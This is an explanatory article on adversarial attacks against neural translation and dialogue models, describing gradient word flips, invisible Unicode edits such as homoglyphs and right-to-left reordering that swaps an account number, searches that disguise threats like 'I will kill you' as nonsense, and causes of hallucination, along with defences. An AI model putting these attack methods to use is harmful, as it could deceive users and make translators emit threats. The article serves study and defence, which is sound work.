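The words in this calculation come from one of the published attacks on Systran. Wallace and colleagues entered "I am feeling grey that HK decided to join China", and the German translation contained "grau". When they changed the last letter of "grey", the translation contained "froh" instead, which made the speaker happy about Hong Kong's decision.

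A plausible explanation is that the two words had nearly equal probabilities. "Ich fühle mich grau" is an odd way to say that one feels gloomy, whereas "froh, dass" (glad that) is everyday German. But Wallace and colleagues could not see Systran's probabilities, so nobody knows how close the two words were.

The edit is also unclear. In the paper's table of examples, both inputs contain the word "grey", and only a coloured "y" marks the second as different. The coloured letter may be a look-alike, such as the Cyrillic у. Another phrase in the same table contains the Latvian letter ņ, so the attack could use some unusual characters. But the paper never discusses look-alikes, though a flip that readers cannot see would have been worth mentioning, so the table may instead contain a misprint that hides an ordinary change of spelling.

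If the letter was a look-alike, Systran probably no longer had the token "grey" and had to produce an adjective from fragments and the rest of the sentence. If the letter was a misprint, the edit might have been a visible misspelling. Either way, this example is poor evidence of what happens when someone changes one ordinary letter. The input is clear in the "I am lee" flip from Wallace and colleagues, but that attack replaced a whole word.

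### Numbers and units

People see 100 and 102 as close together on a scale, but a translation model receives them as tokens, and nothing in the tokens indicates that the numbers differ by 2. Byte-pair encoding also often cuts longer numbers into pieces of uneven length. For example, 1000009 might become "1000" and "009", or "10000" and "09", and the model has to keep track of the zeros across the break. In *As Easy as 1, 2, 3*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) put 1000009 into an English sentence about infections. In the Chinese translations, one commercial system produced 100009 and a research model produced 10009.

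None of this explains why changing one token was enough to make Google's translator turn 102°F into 22°C, the target Wallace and colleagues had picked. The correct conversion is 39°C. Google's training data may have included German texts whose human translators had converted Fahrenheit to Celsius. A model could learn from such texts that an English "°F" often corresponds to a German "°C" with a different number, without learning how to calculate that number. A comfortable room temperature such as 22°C would then be a likely output. This remains a hypothesis, since outsiders have not seen the training data.

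Experiments in *Joint translation and unit conversion for end-to-end localization* (2020) make it more plausible that one changed character can alter a translated word. The researchers trained a Transformer to translate sentences and convert their units at the same time. The model could not learn the conversions from translated sentences without separate conversion exercises. When it had the exercises but no full sentences with converted units, it wrongly ended every test sentence that needed a conversion with "km" or "C". A model can therefore learn to write the new unit without learning to calculate the number.

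Translations also sometimes change a unit without converting the number when no attacker is involved. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists a law question whose Danish version first gives a "200-acre tract" as 200 acres and later as 200 hectares, about two and a half times the area.

Wang and colleagues measured how common number errors are. They wrote template sentences with a gap, filled the gap with random numbers in 25 formats, and counted how often the translation had exactly the right number. They tested two popular commercial systems, which they called A and B, and a set of research models. For English to German, the percentages of correct numbers were:

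| Type of number | System A | System B | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Decimals | 93.8 | 78.1 | 68.8 |
| Numbers written as words | 87.5 | 67.5 | 95.0 |
| Numbers with separators | 83.3 | 80.0 | 80.0 |

Many of the German errors came from punctuation. German uses a comma for decimals and a point for thousands, the reverse of English. One sentence described a disease with a reproduction number between 9.718 and 9.911. Both commercial systems left these figures unchanged, so a German reader would take them to be more than nine thousand.

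Translating large numbers into Chinese takes some arithmetic because Chinese counts them in units of ten thousand (万). For example, 7.415 million should become 741.5万, but the research model wrote 74.15万, a tenth of the right amount. Results were worst for English to Nepali, which has its own digits. System A got only 18% of whole numbers right and once turned 670 cases of COVID-19 into 70,700.

Two newer studies found that the problem persists in language models, at least in small ones. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models*, used Chinese and English business texts. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had error rates of up to 20% on numbers with large units such as "million" and "billion". Kaye (2026), in *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations*, compared five models that can run on an ordinary computer,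 giving one point for the right value and another for the right local format. On numbers translated from English to German, scores ranged from 92% for a general-purpose model with 4 billion parameters to 22% for a model specialised in translation. Neither study covers the strongest current models.

Wang and colleagues suggest several remedies, including splitting numbers into regular groups of digits and checking every number in the output against the input, but they did not test them. A check that could convert units would flag 22°C as a translation of 102°F and accept 39°C.

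Correcting numbers after translation can also introduce errors. Tang and colleagues had language models translate the numbers separately and found this more effective than adding conversion rules or step-by-step reasoning to the prompt. In Kaye's study, correcting numbers with ordinary software cut average accuracy from 50% to 27%, while adding the rules of German and English number formatting to the prompt raised it to 53%. Kaye calls that gain statistically significant, but by the study's own threshold, it is significant over plain translation only when the prompt also specified British English and German as used in Germany.

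### Edits that a reader cannot see

Computers store text as numbers, usually following the Unicode standard, which had assigned numbers to 143,859 characters as of 2021. Many different sequences of these numbers look the same on a screen, but a machine translation system processes the numbers. Boucher and colleagues exploited this difference between what readers see and what the system processes in four ways.

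The simplest change is to insert a zero-width character, as in the "about" example. If the model has no token for it, the model substitutes an "unknown" token, and it may also split the surrounding word into pieces. *Fall of Giants* (Pajola and Conti, 2021) identifies 24 characters suitable for such attacks. Criminals had already used the trick in 2018 to get malicious links past Microsoft's email filters.

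An attacker can also swap a letter for a look-alike from another alphabet. Google's English-to-Russian translator correctly rendered "paypal" as "PayPal". When Boucher and colleagues replaced the Latin a with the Cyrillic а, the translator returned "папа", the Russian word for "father".

Reordering uses control codes that Unicode provides for mixing scripts such as English and Arabic. In one example, the stored text is "Send money to account" followed by a code for right-to-left display and the digits 4321. The screen shows account 1234, but the French translation has 4321. The translator has correctly translated the text it received, but an English speaker who checks the message before sending it will still approve a payment to the wrong account.

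The last method adds a letter followed by a backspace character. The model receives both, although neither is visible on screen. This method is harder to use against someone who copies and pastes the text, because most programs don't copy the deleted letter.

To measure the damage, Boucher and colleagues attacked Facebook's English-to-French translator with 500 sentences, making up to five edits in each. Their program did not use gradients. It started with 32 random sets of edits, combined and altered them for up to ten rounds, and kept those that changed the translation most. The search took about seven minutes per sentence. A single edit often made the translation considerably worse, and further edits did more damage. With five invisible characters, the sentence about the father came out as "Et" repeated dozens of times and scored 0.9.

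They also attacked Google Translate and Microsoft's translation service, using 20 sentences for each and a shorter search. Both were vulnerable, and inputs designed for one also worked against the other. The sample is small, however, and the services may have changed since 2021. All these translation tests aimed to change the output as much as possible, so they do not measure how often an attack can turn one chosen word into another. That is harder, although the account number example shows that invisible edits can sometimes do it precisely.

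Invisible edits also avoid the usual problem with targeted flips, which is that the edit may change what the sentence means to a reader. The reader sees the same sentence before and after the edit.

### Cleaning the input

These attacks exploit the difference between stored and displayed text, so a translation service can block many of them before the text reaches the model. It can delete invisible characters, put reordered text into the order shown on the screen, and carry out any backspaces. But some languages need a few of the invisible characters. Persian, for example, uses one inside words, so a service that translates Persian has to give the model a token for it. Look-alike characters are harder to handle because someone has to decide, across all of Unicode, which characters to treat as versions of the same letter.

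A more general remedy is to make the computer read what a person would see. Boucher and colleagues turned each sentence into an image, used text-recognition software to read it back, and passed the result to the translation system. This stopped all the invisible-character, reordering and deletion attacks and most of the look-alike attacks. But the software misread some normal text, which lowered the BLEU score on unattacked sentences by 6.2%.

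Two years later, some of the same researchers broke this defence. In *When Vision Fails*, Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023) added small accents and other marks to English letters, which people can see but read past. They protected the same Facebook translator with a newer text-recognition model from Microsoft, then searched for harmful combinations of marks. Five marks in a sentence reduced the average quality score on chrF, the measure of shared character sequences, from 60.9 to 24.2. A German-to-English translator that works directly from images of text dropped from 57.9 to 24.5. When 194 people retyped sentences with such marks, between 93% and 98% got each one right.

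The researchers mainly recommend removing the marks before creating the image. Unicode stores them as separate characters that attach to the preceding letter, so a simple filter can find them. They say this fully prevents the attack. The filter they print does remove every mark they used, but it covers only 112 of the 256 marks they count in Unicode. It also leaves accented letters that Unicode stores as single characters, such as é. An attacker might still be able to use what the filter misses.

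For languages that need the marks, they suggest training the model on attacked text instead. They warn that too much of this training may teach the model to recognise characters that people can no longer read.

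## Malicious nonsense: finding meaningless input with a harmful translation

Wallace and colleagues started with a plain English threat that the model already translated into the German they wanted, then changed the English into nonsense that still translated as a threat. They started from a real threat because trying random strings until one translated as a threat would be hopeless.

### Taking a threat apart

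One of the starting sentences is "I will kill you". The attacker runs it through the imitation model and records the German output, say "Ich werde dich töten". The loss is the cross-entropy of that whole German sentence, so it is low from the start. In each round, the attacker chooses a replacement token in the same way as for a targeted flip. The attacker stops when a replacement changes the German output, and keeps the last version of the input from before that change.

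With invented words and figures, the search might go like this:

| Round | English input | Probability of "Ich werde dich töten" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | I will kill you | 61% | Ich werde dich töten |
| 1 | I werd kill you | 55% | Ich werde dich töten |
| 2 | Ihh werd kill you | 41% | Ich werde dich töten |
| 3 | Ihh werd kill yolk | 27% | a different sentence |

The attacker keeps "Ihh werd kill you". The threat became less likely in every round, but this doesn't matter until another German sentence becomes more likely than it.

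The English becomes nonsense because every round has to replace something, and most tokens in the vocabulary are unrelated to the sentence. The loss doesn't reward nonsense, and by that measure it would often be best to leave the sentence unchanged.

Finding malicious nonsense takes almost the same method as a targeted flip, but the aim is reversed. The attacker changes as many tokens as possible and stops just before the output changes, whereas in a flip the attacker changes as few as possible and stops once it does. The attacks should also suit different sentences, because a flip is easiest when two output words are nearly tied, while malicious nonsense should be easiest when the threat has a large lead, since each replacement reduces that lead.

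On their copies of the Google, Bing and Systran systems, Wallace and colleagues could alter 88% to 91% of the test sentences without changing the translation, replacing an average of 29% to 37% of the tokens in those sentences. But the test sentences were the 200 news sentences they had used for targeted flips, not threats. The altered versions didn't have to be nonsense either, since replacing one word with a harmless synonym would count as a success. The results are better evidence that many changes to the input don't affect the models' translations than that an attacker can usually disguise a threat. Far fewer of the altered sentences worked on the commercial systems.

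### Nonsense or bad spelling?

In this method's best-known result, Wallace and colleagues give two versions of the input that Google translated as "I will bomb the country". The body of the paper has "I miii IllIII wgoing rr tobobombier the Laaand", and the table of examples has "miei llll going ro tobobombier the Land". They don't explain the difference, and both strings may have worked.

The version in the table is easier to read because "going", "the" and "Land" are intact. "Land" is also the German word for country. An English speaker who had to guess the meaning would probably say "going to bomb the land", which is close to Google's translation.

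Wallace and colleagues mention a related failure, in which the search merely finds a paraphrase. If it replaced "kill" with "murder", the German might stay the same and would still be correct. They report that this rarely happened, but they give no count. Paraphrases can be expected sometimes, because the search selects for tokens that keep the translation likely, and synonyms do. But any word has only a few synonyms, so the search soon has to use other tokens.

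"Tobobombier" is neither a paraphrase nor complete nonsense, so it is hard to say how badly Google erred. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), which describes a translator for some 200 languages, offers a standard. A translator should faithfully render toxic language in the source but never add any, an error known as added toxicity. By this standard, it should translate "I will kill you" as a threat but should not produce a threat from random letters. Whether Google added toxicity when it translated the bomb string depends on whether the source already contains a badly spelled threat, and a reasonable person could say that it does.

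The method may be able to produce more convincing nonsense than this. Wallace and colleagues say they deliberately made their attacks somewhat ludicrous to avoid exposing failures that could do real harm.

### Replacing real words

A year earlier, in *Exploring the Robustness of NMT Systems to Nonsensical Inputs*, Chaturvedi, KP and Garain (2019) had asked how many words they could replace in a sentence before its translation changed. They used sentences from TED talks and were not looking for threats. But their replacements were whole English words (about 9,700 for the English-German system), so bad spelling explains less of their results.

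Their search first chooses a position and then a word to put there. It chooses the position with

r = argmin_i ‖∂L/∂e_i‖

where L is the loss of the original translation and e_i is the embedding of token i. The double bars mean the length of the gradient. If the gradient at one token is (3, −1), its length is about 3.2, and if the gradient at another is (0.1, 0.2), its length is about 0.2. The search picks the second token because changing it should have little effect on the translation.

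To choose the new word, the search fills that position with an equal blend of all the permitted words. It then uses gradients to adjust each word's share, making the original translation more likely. When one word has held more than 90% of the blend for ten steps in a row, the search takes that word. If no word has done so after 1,000 steps, it takes the word with the largest share.

The search always accepts the first replacement. After that, it accepts a replacement at a new position only if the resulting loss is lower than that of the last accepted version or the original sentence, whichever is higher. The search can therefore insert a wrong word that makes the old translation less likely, then look for other wrong words that make it likely again. It goes through the sentence up to five times.

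Chaturvedi and colleagues tried each half of the method against a simpler alternative. For the position, the alternative was a random choice. For the word, it was HotFlip, the gradient ranking that began with single letters. On 500 sentences and an English-to-German Transformer, they got these results:

| Choice of position | Choice of word | Translation unchanged | Words replaced, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
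| Random | HotFlip | 35.0% | 26% |
| Smallest gradient | HotFlip | 45.0% | 26% |
| Random | Blend | 50.2% | 40% |
| Smallest gradient | Blend | 61.6% | 41% |

The full method succeeded more often and replaced more words. An older recurrent translator was more vulnerable. Its German output stayed the same for 67.8% of the sentences, with 58% of the words replaced.

The 61.6% doesn't show that this attack is weaker than the 2020 one, which scored 88% to 91%, because the two studies measured success differently. Wallace and colleagues stopped each search just before the translation changed, so a sentence counted as a failure only if they couldn't change anything in it. Chaturvedi and colleagues ran each search to its end and then checked whether the translation was still identical.

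Chaturvedi and colleagues also took the paraphrase problem more seriously. Two different sentences can deserve the same translation, either because they mean the same thing or because the target language doesn't mark the difference. For example, "He is playing guitar" and "She plays guitar" would have the same translation in a language without gender markers or a continuous tense. To rule this out, the researchers ran each original sentence and its altered version through three other translation systems and used BLEU to measure how similar the two translations were. The score was 89 for the Transformer under attack, 21 for a recurrent English-to-German system, and 31 and 27 for two English-to-French systems. The changes therefore affected the other systems' translations much more than those of the attacked system.

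This is good evidence that the German language was not the reason, but weaker evidence that the input had lost its meaning. A misspelling that a reader would hardly notice can often change a system's translation a lot, so a changed translation doesn't prove that the meaning changed. The printed examples are also mixed evidence. "So the whole is literally more than the sum of its parts" became "Small the whole is bucks more than number sum Von His parts rank", and the German translation of both was the correct "Das Ganze ist mehr als die Summe seiner Teile". The second sentence is gibberish, but a reader could still recognise the saying. In another example, "many, many problems" became "numerous supported stays behold problems", and the French kept "de nombreux problèmes", which is a fair translation of "numerous problems".

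The opening example has a different weakness, because the model mistranslated the original sentence. The attack changed "Not a single body should remain undiscovered or unidentified" to "unaware topic single body should remain undsubmitted covered Within uniunclear fied surely". The model reads "undiscovered" as "und", "is" and "covered", and the attack replaced "is" with "submitted". The German translation was the same before and after the attack, and says that no body should remain "unbehandelt oder geklärt" (untreated or cleared up). The attack may therefore have removed little of the meaning that the model had captured from the original.

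This translator was trained on only about 168,000 sentence pairs, whereas the imitation models of 2020 were trained on about 4.5 million. More training data might make a model more sensitive to changes in its input. But the attacker could still replace about a third of the tokens when attacking the 2020 models, so the fault is not confined to models trained on little data.

### Searching with queries alone

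Both of these searches need gradients. In *Translate your gibberish*, Chertkov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2023) searched without them, directly on DeepL, Google and Yandex. They looked for strings of seven Russian letters that are not words but have a meaningful English translation. The 33-letter Russian alphabet gives about 42.6 billion possible seven-letter strings, and they limited themselves to 1,000 translations per system.

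To score a string automatically, they needed a measure of how much a text looks like language. They used perplexity, calculated with the language model GPT-2:

s(w) = exp[ −(1/d) Σ_i log p(w_i | w_<i) ]

Here d is the number of tokens, and p(w_i | w_<i) is the probability that GPT-2 gives to each token after seeing the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Ordinary text has a low perplexity and gibberish a high one. The search then minimises

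P(w) = s(T(w)) − s(w) + penalty

where T(w) is the English translation of w. A string does well if its translation looks like normal English and the string itself does not look like normal text. The penalty is a large number that excludes translations shorter than five characters or containing anything other than letters.

The search keeps a probability distribution over all possible strings, in a compressed form because 42.6 billion separate probabilities would be too many to handle. In each round, it draws 50 strings, has them translated, and shifts the distribution towards the five with the lowest P. With 1,000 translations, it can run 20 rounds. It uses only the text of the translations, which any visitor to the website can see.

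DeepL turned "быелръъ" into "formerly", Google turned "ъувщжёь" into "Knight", and Yandex turned "здблоьп" into "hello". DeepL also produced obscenities, including "What the fuck" for "чёхёшьч". Chertkov and colleagues list the 33 best-scoring strings for each system, and even these are a mixed lot:

| System | English words or phrases | "Kommersant" | Meaningless letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepL | 13 | 0 | 20 |
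| Google | 19 | 11 | 3 |
| Yandex | 12 | 4 | 17 |

The meaningless outputs, such as "bjklsh" for "бжкльлш", are mostly the Russian letters in Latin script, a sensible way to handle an unknown name. All 15 strings that produced "Kommersant", the name of a Russian newspaper, begin with the letter ъ. No Russian word begins with ъ, but the newspaper uses it as its emblem, and the translators probably learned the association from news text.

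Some of these translations have a plausible explanation. DeepL translated "быншийя" as "former", and the Russian for "former" is "бывший", so the string is close to a spelling mistake. The string "чёхёшьч", whose translation was obscene, begins with "чё", slang for "what", and another string, translated as "Fucking", begins with the root of a Russian swear word. The scoring does little to exclude such cases because GPT-2 was trained almost entirely on English, so its scores are a poor measure of whether seven Cyrillic letters resemble a Russian word. There is no obvious explanation of this kind for the translation of "ъувщжёь" as "Knight".

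Chertkov and colleagues then joined seven of the best strings together and searched for combinations with fluent translations. DeepL translated one as "Greetings from the Greetings Department of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs". A Yandex translation began "I feel like I'm on the right side" and then repeated "of the right side" several times. The researchers picked three expressive examples for each system by hand and say that the phrases were not always this good, so the examples don't show how often the search succeeded. When they used chains of 49 strings, DeepL produced English phrases that it could not translate back into Russian, and in one case the Russian output was empty.

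The researchers also say that their Google results are not fully reproducible in modern browsers. They got these results with an old version of Chrome, which loaded an older version of the translator. The DeepL and Yandex results could still be reproduced when they wrote the paper.

A translation service could use the same perplexity score to detect such strings. Wallace and colleagues likewise point out that a language model can detect that their malicious nonsense is ungrammatical. But a message full of typing errors would also score badly, and its sender may need the translation.

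### A threat chosen in advance

Chertkov and colleagues could not choose what the translators wrote. Their score rewards any fluent English, so the obscenities turned up by chance. *Detecting Egregious Responses in Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (He and Glass, 2018) addresses a much harder problem, finding an input, however meaningless, that makes a model produce a harmful sentence chosen in advance.

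Their models generated conversational replies rather than translations, but had the same basic encoder-decoder design as the older recurrent translators. The researchers trained them on technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system, recorded telephone conversations, and film subtitles. Then they wrote 1,000 malicious replies, such as "shut up" and "i will kill you".

The search starts from random words and goes through the input one position at a time. At each position, it uses the gradient to pick 100 candidate words, tries each in the model and keeps the best. It makes up to 50 passes through the input, and the whole search runs ten times from different random words.

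With greedy decoding, He and Glass found no inputs that produced malicious replies from the models trained on technical support or telephone conversations. For the film subtitle models, they found inputs that produced 3% and 6.6% of the malicious replies, depending on the model's design. One such input was "in 's the help go we? . it get go stupid,!", which got the reply "shut up". Films contain many insults and threats, so these models were trained on such replies.

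A rate of zero could also mean that the search was too weak to find inputs that do exist. He and Glass tested this with 500 normal replies that the Ubuntu models had given to real messages, so a suitable input was certain to exist for each. The search found one for 65% of the replies in one model and 83% in the other. It misses some inputs, but if the models could have produced many of the malicious replies, it would almost certainly have found inputs for a few. They also used sequences of random common words as targets, and the search found no inputs that produced them in any model.

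In the paper's better-known and more alarming result, He and Glass found inputs to the stronger of the two Ubuntu models that gave 58% of the malicious replies a higher average probability per word than real human replies. When they required the input to look like normal language, the share was still 49%. But this threshold is low, because the real replies averaged only about 2% per word. A reply of four words and an end marker, at 2% each, has a probability of about three in a billion. Such a small probability matters for a chatbot that draws its words at random and talks to millions of people, but much less for a translator that picks the most likely words.

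A fixed threat was hard to reach here, whereas Wallace and colleagues could simply choose one. The models differed in age and design, but the main reason is probably that a translator has to be able to produce threats. A polite support agent should never reply "I will kill you", and nothing in a good set of training chats would teach a model to say it. A translator, however, has to translate that sentence as "Ich werde dich töten". He and Glass also note that such an output is not necessarily wrong in machine translation. The attacker can therefore start with an input that already produces the threat and only has to disguise it.

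This gives the attacker control over the exact wording, but the disguise is often incomplete. "Bomb" is still visible in "tobobombier", as are "whole", "sum" and "parts" in the TED example. Chertkov and colleagues started without a sentence to disguise, but they had to accept whatever English the translator produced. None of the four studies started from random text and made a translator produce a threat chosen in advance, which would be the clearest demonstration of malicious nonsense.

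Attacks on related systems suggest that it may be possible to find meaningless input with a harmful translation. *Talking Nonsense* (2024) describes a search that turns a row of exclamation marks into 20 tokens of gibberish that make a language model write a chosen text, which can be toxic. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) reports that such prompts are easier to find when the chosen text is short and resembles the training data. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes crafted sounds that make a speech translator output a meaning the attacker has chosen, even when they are played aloud in a room.

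## Why translators turn nonsense into fluent sentences

People have obtained ominous messages from Google Translate by repeating a word, without using a search program. In 2018 Motherboard, Vice's technology site, reported that typing "dog" 19 times and translating it from Maori to English produced a warning of the apocalypse, which began "Doomsday Clock is three minutes at twelve" and later said "we are increasingly approaching the end times and Jesus' return". Strings of "ag", entered as Somali, produced phrases about the "sons of Gershon" and the "name of the LORD". *Google Translate's AI Is Rendering Gibberish Into Spooky Religious Prophecies* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that Reddit users had noticed the pattern in the preceding weeks. Some people blamed demons, and others suspected that Google had trained the system on private messages.

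Google denied using private messages and said the system was simply producing nonsense from nonsense. Alexander Rush, then at Harvard, told Motherboard that a neural translator is "trained to produce something, at all costs, that also looks like human language". Sean Colbath of BBN Technologies said that Somali, Hawaiian and Maori have relatively little translated text. The Bible exists in many languages, so Google might have trained on it, and the model might be repeating pieces of it. Google declined to say whether it used religious texts.

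Colbath's explanation fits the Somali output well, since the sons of Gershon appear in the Book of Numbers. It fits the Maori message less well, because the Doomsday Clock is a modern symbol that isn't in the Bible. If that sentence came from training text, a recent religious website is a more likely source. Motherboard also considered whether pranksters had used the button for suggesting better translations, but Rush thought Google's filters would probably catch that. The message disappeared after Motherboard showed it to Google, so outsiders could no longer investigate it.

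An earlier case involved "lorem ipsum", the scrambled Latin that web designers use to fill unfinished pages. Krebs on Security (2014), a blog about computer crime, reported that Google translated it from Latin as "China". With capital letters it became "NATO", and "lorem ipsum ipsum ipsum Lorem" became "China is very very sexy". The security researchers who found this wondered whether someone was using the translator to pass secret messages. Google then stopped translating "lorem" and said it had fixed a bug that matched the placeholder text with unrelated English.

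Google's account is plausible because a website may have a finished English page and a foreign version that still contains the placeholder, and a program that collects translations could wrongly pair the two. A columnist in the NZ Herald wrote that someone had apparently planted the translations as a clue in an elaborate game, but this conflicts with Google's account and little evidence supports it. Google's translator in 2014 used statistical patterns in translated documents and was not yet a neural network. The lorem ipsum case therefore shows what mismatched training text can do, but it can't explain how a neural translator handles nonsense.

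### Why the translator always has an answer

A neural translator learns from pairs of real sentences. If no training example pairs a meaningless string with a reply such as "this is not Maori", training doesn't teach it to give that reply. The decoder must still divide all the probability among the words in its vocabulary, whatever the source text.

Suppose the decoder has written "We are approaching the" and must choose the next word. Bayes' rule again separates what the English suggests from what the source suggests:

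P(y | s, g) = P(y | g) × P(s | y, g) / Σ_y′ [P(y′ | g) × P(s | y′, g)]

Here y is a possible next word, s is the source and g is the English written so far. As before, the network doesn't calculate these factors separately. The table uses invented figures to compare a Maori sentence about a boat nearing a harbour with "dog" typed 19 times. "Fit" is how well the source matches each word, relative to "end".

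| Next word | Probability from the English alone | Fit with the boat sentence | Result | Fit with "dog dog dog…" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| end | 50% | 1 | 4% | 1 | 50% |
| village | 8% | 5 | 4% | 1 | 8% |
| harbour | 2% | 500 | 88% | 1 | 2% |
| all others | 40% | 1 | 4% | 1 | 40% |

The boat sentence outweighs the English and makes "harbour" by far the most likely word. The repeated "dog" fits every word equally badly, so it has no influence and the decoder writes "end". How badly it fits doesn't matter, because even if the string were a million times less likely than any real Maori sentence, that factor would appear in every row and cancel out.

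After "We are approaching the end", the next word is even easier to guess from the English alone. The decoder can continue this way until it has produced a fluent sentence with little or no basis in the source, called a hallucination.

The way translators learn may make this worse. In training, the decoder usually continues a human translation, but in use it continues its own, including any mistakes. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, found that this mismatch, called exposure bias, partly caused hallucinations when a translator was given a different kind of text from what it was trained on.

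Researchers can estimate how much the source influences each output word. *No Language Left Behind* does this with ALTI+, a method that tracks every token's contribution through the layers of the network and expresses the contributions as shares that add up to 1. In one example, a Wolof sentence about biological clocks was translated into English as a remark about "self-absorbed idiots". The source contributed 0.35 to the word "idiots", and the English already written contributed 0.65. When the same model correctly translated "Nazis" from German, the source contributed 0.77. These examples are hand-picked, but they show the decoder relying on its own English much as in the invented calculation.

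Some nonsense, such as "tobobombier", works differently. The source probably contributed a good deal to the translation, while the decoder's knowledge of German turned the fragments into a clean sentence.

### One extra word

Even a normal sentence can lose its influence on the translation after a small change. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) showed that many common designs of the time were susceptible. According to *Hallucination*, an online summary of the work, the researchers inserted one token into German sentences that a recurrent translator had handled reasonably well. They counted a hallucination if the new English translation had almost nothing in common with the old one.

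Adding one token to a sentence could make the translator hallucinate on 73% of the sentences with greedy decoding and 48% with beam search. A small Transformer hallucinated about 15% of the time. The researchers could choose from hundreds of tokens and several positions, so these figures don't mean that a random extra word would ruin half of all translations.

Adding sentences with inserted tokens to the training data significantly reduced the problem. The protection was strongest against the kinds of tokens and positions used in training, so the model didn't learn to ignore stray words in general.

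In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) suspected that the vulnerable sentences are those a model has memorised rather than learned to translate. To find these, they trained ten Transformers on different random subsets of 160,000 German-English sentence pairs. A sentence's memorisation value was the average quality of its translation by models that had trained on it, minus the average for models that had not. "Mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam", translated as "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble", had a value of 0.94 out of 1, so the models translated it well only if they had trained on it.

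They then put common words in front of the 100 most memorised sentences and 100 others. At least one of 30 words caused a hallucination in 51 of the memorised sentences, compared with 1 of the others. The gap depends on how they measured memorisation, and it shrank to 8 against 4 when they counted only translations that matched the human one exactly.

### Learning from mismatched pairs

Raunak and colleagues also tested whether bad training data causes hallucinations in sentences that nobody has altered. They added 21,000 mismatched pairs to the training data, about 12% of the total, in four different patterns. Then they had each model translate 21 German sentences and checked the results by hand:

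| Mismatched pairs added | Result for the 21 sentences | BLEU on the normal test |
|---|---|---|
| None | No hallucinations | 33.7 |
| Different sources, different translations | 7 hallucinations | 33.8 |
| Different sources, the same few translations | 9 hallucinations, 8 of them copied from training | 33.3 |
| The same few sources, different translations | 16 outputs stuck in repetition | 34.0 |
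| The same few sources, each with one wrong translation | All 21 wrong translations reproduced | 33.9 |

The last two results are less surprising because the training data contained each of those 21 German sentences a thousand times. In the second and third rows, the test sentences were new to the models. One of these test sentences meant that a situation was unpleasant and should be avoided in future. The model trained on a few English sentences as translations of many different German ones translated it as a statement that a football player "had never experienced a victory like this".

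This is the best experimental support for Colbath's idea that a translator can reproduce pieces of its training text. Developers might miss the problem because the BLEU scores barely changed. The effect was weaker from English to German, where the same kind of mismatched data produced only two hallucinations, both copies.

Lorem ipsum resembles the fourth row, where one source is paired with many unrelated English texts. That pattern caused these neural models to get stuck in repetition. "China is very very sexy" is slightly repetitive too, but it came from an older kind of system, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

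Hallucinations can also spread from one model to another. Developers often train a small translator on the output of a larger one, a method called distillation. Raunak and colleagues automatically counted 41 likely hallucinations in their original training translations. The count rose to 120 when a model trained on that clean data retranslated the same sentences, and to 688 when the model that produced the football player did.

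### How often large translators hallucinate

These experiments used small models, so they provide little evidence of how often users of a larger system would see a hallucination. In *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023) tested M2M-100, a family of openly available Transformers that translate among 100 languages, and SMaLL100, a small model distilled from the largest M2M-100 model.

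The researchers misspelled words, changed capital letters or put common tokens at the start of English sentences, then translated the sentences into 31 languages. Average hallucination rates were below 0.3% for every model and group of languages. For the languages with the most training data, the three M2M-100 models didn't hallucinate. The rates were far below those of 2018, partly because the models were better and partly because the researchers applied a few ordinary errors instead of trying hundreds of insertions.

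Unaltered sentences caused more trouble. The next table gives average hallucination rates for Wikipedia text translated between English and 32 other languages:

| Model | Parameters | Little training data | Medium | Plenty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2M-100, small | 418 million | 15.2% | 0.25% | 0.03% |
| M2M-100, medium | 1.2 billion | 12.5% | 0.11% | 0.01% |
| M2M-100, large | 12 billion | 11.2% | 0.03% | 0% |
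| SMaLL100 | 330 million | 2.4% | 0.06% | 0.01% |

The averages in the first column are high largely because of a few very bad language pairs. For the largest model, the average was 11.2% but the median was only 2.2%. Translation out of English was also worse than translation into it, at 6.2% against 1.8% for the small M2M-100 model.

SMaLL100 was the smallest model but did best where data was scarce. Its decoder has 3 layers instead of 12, and Guerreiro and colleagues think a weaker decoder has to rely more on the source. That would fit the idea that hallucinations come from a decoder relying too much on the text it has already produced. But SMaLL100 also trained on equal amounts of text for every language pair, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the smaller decoder from that of the balanced training data.

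The study's detection method also makes its evidence partly circular. Guerreiro and colleagues used ALTI+ to find translations in which the source contributed unusually little, so the hallucinations they found were bound to have a low source contribution. They had reason to trust ALTI+, because earlier tests against human judgments had shown that it separates such hallucinations well from other translations.

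More recent work suggests that distillation can pass on fewer hallucinations. *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) trained small models on several of a larger model's translations of each sentence instead of one, and these models hallucinated less in most language pairs. English to Bambara was an exception, because the larger model translated this pair so poorly that using more of its translations added more bad examples.

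### Why the output is sometimes abusive

If a decoder falls back on familiar sentences, its training text determines which ones. No Language Left Behind counted offensive words in its training data and found more in film and video subtitles than in most other sources. In an inspected sample, many of the offensive sentences belonged to mismatched pairs. Usually one side contained an insult and the other had nothing corresponding to it, so a model trained on such pairs learns to add insults.

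Meta used the Bible as its baseline for offensive language because the Bible exists in so many languages. Meta's training data therefore included religious text, which makes it more plausible that Google's did too, but doesn't prove it.

More than one in eight of the hallucinations that Guerreiro and colleagues found in Tamil contained offensive language, and different models produced the same offensive text for unrelated English sentences. The researchers found exact matches for some of this text in Common Crawl, the collection of web pages from which the training data came. Nobody has published such a match for the doomsday messages.

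A translator can also add toxicity without hallucinating, by translating a harmless word as an offensive one. According to VentureBeat, Google had to fix its translator in 2015 because it offered homophobic slurs as Spanish, French and Portuguese translations of "gay".

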